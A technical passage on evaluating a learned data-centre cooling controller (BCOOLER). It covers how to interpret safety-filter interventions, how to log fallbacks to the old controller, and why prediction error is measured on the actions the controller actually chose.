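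If the safety filter never changed an action during the test, a record without violations is no evidence that the filter works. If it intervened often and violations were rare, it may have prevented some, or it may have blocked harmless actions. BCOOLER's search can reject thousands of candidate actions at every step, so the total number of rejections is less useful than how often the action with the lowest predicted energy use failed the check, and which limit it failed. A limit that accounts for most interventions is worth investigating, because either its bound is too strict or the policy is relying on the filter to stay within it.

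The log should record the start, end and cause of every fallback to the old controller. It should also record the weather and load at the time, since a policy that is off for 5% of all hours may be off for half of the hottest ones.

Prediction error should be measured on the actions the controller chooses, because the search favours actions whose danger the model underestimates, and a low average error on past records is not enough. For each action it sends, the controller should save the predicted worst reading, the margin and the model version, then add the actual worst reading when the horizon ends. It has to save the prediction at the time, because a model retrained the next day will have been trained on the outcome and will look more accurate than the one that made the decision. An average error of 0.3°F in the dangerous direction can show up within days, long before the plant has enough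 violations to count.
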